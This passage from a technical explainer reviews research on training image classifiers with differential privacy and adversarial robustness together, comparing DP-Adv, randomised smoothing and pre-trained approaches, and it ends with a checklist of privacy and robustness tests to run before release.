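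If the trainer clipped the gradient of each altered copy of a record separately, ten copies could change the sum by 10C, where C is the clipping limit. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by averaging the copies' gradients and clipping the average. The standard privacy guarantee then holds for both random and adversarial copies, unless the perturbation for one record depends on other records in the batch.

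Accuracy is a harder problem. Robust learning needs more data, larger networks and long training, and DP-SGD makes all of these less effective. The trainer adds noise to every weight's gradient, so a larger network receives more noise in total, while the limit on each record's gradient stays the same. Every extra step uses up some of the allowed εₚ, which may force the trainer to stop before the network converges. The loss is then often still steep around many test images, so a small perturbation can change the network's prediction. Adversarial training also deliberately makes every record harder, and clipping reduces the influence of hard records because they tend to have the largest gradients.

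### How well do the combinations work?

*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2020) presented StoBatch, an early attempt that adds randomness to both the images and the network's internal features. In 2021 Zhiqi Bu, Ping Li and Weijie Zhao proposed a simpler method, DP-Adv, which replaces each training image with one PGD-perturbed copy and then applies DP-SGD. They reported better accuracy and robustness than with StoBatch.

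Thakkar and colleagues tested DP-Adv independently. The perturbation budget was 0.25 for MNIST, 0.15 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | εₚ | Private training: accuracy | Adversarial training: accuracy / robust accuracy | DP-Adv: accuracy / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 94.7% | 99.1% / 94.6% | 94.7% / 73.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 81.9% | 85.7% / 76.7% | 72.5% / 47.0% |
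| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 54.6% | 66.0% / 33.7% | 43.1% / 24.4% |

On MNIST, adding adversarial training to private training (DP-Adv) did not reduce accuracy, but the network was much less robust than one trained without privacy. On CIFAR-10, the DP-Adv network misclassified more than half of the unaltered images.

Membership attacks on the CIFAR-10 network did no better than guessing, and attacks on individual classes were right about 50% to 52% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues conclude that DP-Adv is as private in practice as private training alone. But the network did about equally well on training and test images, so a threshold attack was very unlikely to detect a leak, and they didn't try LiRA. The formal guarantee that an attack can identify at most 2% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate is better evidence of privacy than the failed attack.

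#### Private networks with certified robustness

Wu and colleagues combined DP-SGD with randomised smoothing, which gives a guarantee against small perturbations. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation s, and the top two answers have probabilities p_A and p_B, no perturbation of Euclidean size below

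r = (s/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With s = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius r is 0.32. Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so the method estimates them from samples and the guarantee has a small chance of failing.

This only works if the base network is accurate on noisy images, so Wu and colleagues trained it on noisy or adversarially perturbed copies, using the averaging trick described above. The table shows test accuracy, then certified accuracy at r = 0.25, with s = 0.25. All the private networks have εₚ = 3.

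| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.1% / 83.6% | 89.3% / 55.5% | 94.8% / 9.5% |
| Private | 98.1% / 88.3% | 85.9% / 53.2% | 89.7% / 3.3% |
| Private, noisy copies | 98.1% / 95.7% | 84.8% / 75.8% | 87.6% / 41.8% |
| Private, adversarial copies | 98.1% / 96.0% | 84.0% / 75.9% | 87.9% / 44.3% |

Training on noisy copies raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3% to 41.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 2 points. Adversarial copies did slightly better in that setting but worse when s was larger, and they take much longer to make. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend plain noise for private training. Their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was up to 2.5 times that of the best earlier method.

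The robustness guarantee is for small perturbations. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation with a Euclidean size of 0.25 is about the same as changing every value by one brightness level. The high accuracy on CIFAR-10 also depends on pre-training with ImageNet photographs, which the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. The comparison includes no network trained on noisy copies without privacy, so it doesn't show how much training with privacy reduced robustness.

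#### Adversarial training on pre-trained features

The highest robust accuracy comes from *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022). Bu and Zhang took a network pre-trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs and adversarially trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

| Privacy | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
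|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 89.1% | 67.0% |
| εₚ = 8 | 91.7% | 86.1% | 57.8% |
| εₚ = 2 | 90.5% | 83.8% | 53.6% |

An adversarially trained ResNet-50 without privacy protection had 87.0% accuracy and 53.5% robust accuracy at 8/255. Compared with that model, privacy at an εₚ of 2 lowered this network's accuracy by 3 points and its robust accuracy by 13 points.

These results are surprisingly good. The lower layers came from ordinary pre-training, which normally gives almost no protection at 8/255. Bu and Zhang trained all the layers of face classifiers on CelebA with DP-RMSprop, a close relative of DP-SGD, and without adversarial training. The classifiers' robust accuracy was about 10% at best at 2/255 and practically zero at 4/255. Someone else should repeat the CIFAR-10 experiment with AutoAttack on the complete network before developers rely on its results.

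Pre-training helps less when the public images are unlike the private ones. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, rotated the CIFAR-10 images used for private fine-tuning but not those used for pre-training. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 91% with no rotation to 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. Results from pre-training on ImageNet and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 may therefore not carry over to a hospital that pre-trains on ordinary photographs and fine-tunes on medical images.

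### Does private training itself weaken robustness?

Researchers disagree about whether DP-SGD makes a network easier to fool even without adversarial training. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) concluded that it does in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, but Bu and Zhang concluded that private networks can be more robust than standard ones.

In earlier results, some private networks seemed to resist PGD. Boenisch and colleagues suspected gradient masking, where small perturbations can still fool a network but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. PGD follows the gradients, so it fails and the network looks robust.

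They trained two small MNIST networks with different amounts of noise (σ) and clipping limits (C). On one of them, with σ = 2 or 3 and C = 10, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never managed to fool the network on all the images. They then ran a boundary attack, which uses only predicted labels, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works. The table gives the boundary attack's success rate at a Euclidean perturbation size of 1, then the perturbation size the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to succeed on every image.

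| Training | Custom network | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.1% / 1.20 | 27.5% / 1.21 |
| Private, σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 21.6% / 1.37 | 38.5% / 1.06 |
| Private, σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 86.9% / 0.45 | 57.2% / 0.83 |
| Private, σ = 2, C = 10 | 98.3% / 0.29 | 65.2% / 0.63 |

The easiest network to fool was the custom one that had seemed to resist PGD. Most of its gradients were either zero or far larger than a standard network's, which is consistent with gradient masking.

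But the table supports a narrower conclusion than the one Boenisch and colleagues drew. The second and third rows have the same privacy guarantee, because the noise grows in proportion to the clipping limit, C. They differ only in C, and with C = 1 the custom network was about as robust as the standard one. Boenisch and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.05 throughout, so raising C from 1 to 10 made the random part of every update ten times larger.

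Bu and Zhang found the same sensitivity on CIFAR-10. They trained the last layer of the pre-trained network without adversarial training, once with settings chosen for accuracy and once with settings chosen for robustness at 2/255.

| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy, tuned for accuracy | 94.6% | 59.6% | 16.0% |
| No privacy, tuned for robustness | 94.3% | 79.8% | 53.6% |
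| εₚ = 2, tuned for accuracy | 92.9% | 33.2% | 0.2% |
| εₚ = 2, tuned for robustness | 89.7% | 81.1% | 68.9% |

The settings affected robustness far more than privacy did. A developer who tuned them only for accuracy would find that privacy destroys robustness, but would find that it helps if they tuned for robustness instead.

Bu and Zhang also give a theoretical reason why it might help. In standard training, hard records have large gradients and pull the decision boundary towards the best position for unaltered data. Clipping makes every record pull about equally, which in their example moves the boundary closer to the most robust position. The proof covers a linear classifier that learns a single number. The argument also leaves out the noise, so it supports only clipping, which a developer could use without any privacy guarantee. The attacks that Bu and Zhang report on the CIFAR-10 networks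 also all use gradients, so they can't rule out gradient masking, whereas a boundary attack could.

Xu and Chen's 2026 analysis supports the view that privacy and robustness conflict. They derive an upper limit on a two-layer network's loss under attack. Part of that limit grows with the noise added for privacy and with the square root of the number of training steps, because the noise builds up in the weights and large weights amplify a perturbation. But a higher upper limit doesn't prove that the actual loss is higher. In their experiment with an εₚ of 3, a CIFAR-10 network had 58% accuracy and only 3% robust accuracy at 4/255, but they give no figure for the same network trained without privacy, which would probably have done about as badly.

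Certified accuracy doesn't depend on an attacker's gradients, so gradient masking doesn't distort it. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, private training alone raised certified accuracy by 5 points on MNIST and lowered it by 2 on Fashion-MNIST and 6 on CIFAR-10. Private training doesn't always weaken robustness, but with the wrong settings it can weaken it severely. A developer who needs robustness has to train for it separately.

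### What to measure before releasing a model

Someone releasing a robust model trained on personal data should measure how many training records an attacker can identify with confidence. The best available test is LiRA, adapted to robust networks:

1. Hold back several thousand records as known non-members. With 10,000 of them, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means ten false alarms.
2. Train shadow models with the same adversarial training method, perturbation budget and stopping rule as the model to be released.
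3. Run LiRA on the unaltered records, then again on perturbed versions, trying budgets at and slightly above the one used in training.
4. Report the share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate, using whichever version finds more.
5. Do the same for a standard model and for an adversarially trained one stopped earlier.

The comparison in the last step shows how much of the leak comes from adversarial training and how much early stopping would remove. If full LiRA takes too much compute, the version that uses only shadow models trained without the record being tested is a reasonable substitute. A simple confidence threshold can miss the people at greatest risk, so it is not a reasonable substitute.

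A developer who used DP-SGD should also publish εₚ and δ, explain how the training code drew its batches, and say whether the guarantee covers a record or a person. For robustness, the developer should run AutoAttack and an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, since gradient masking is a known risk of private training. If the label-only attack does better, the gradients are probably masked and the robust accuracy from gradient-based attacks is too high.

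Face-recognition models also need an inversion test, because a network can reveal what a person looks like even when an attacker can't tell whether it was trained on a particular photograph of them. The tester should adapt the attack to the model and ask people to compare the reconstructions with real photographs, because automatic evaluators give conflicting results for robust networks.
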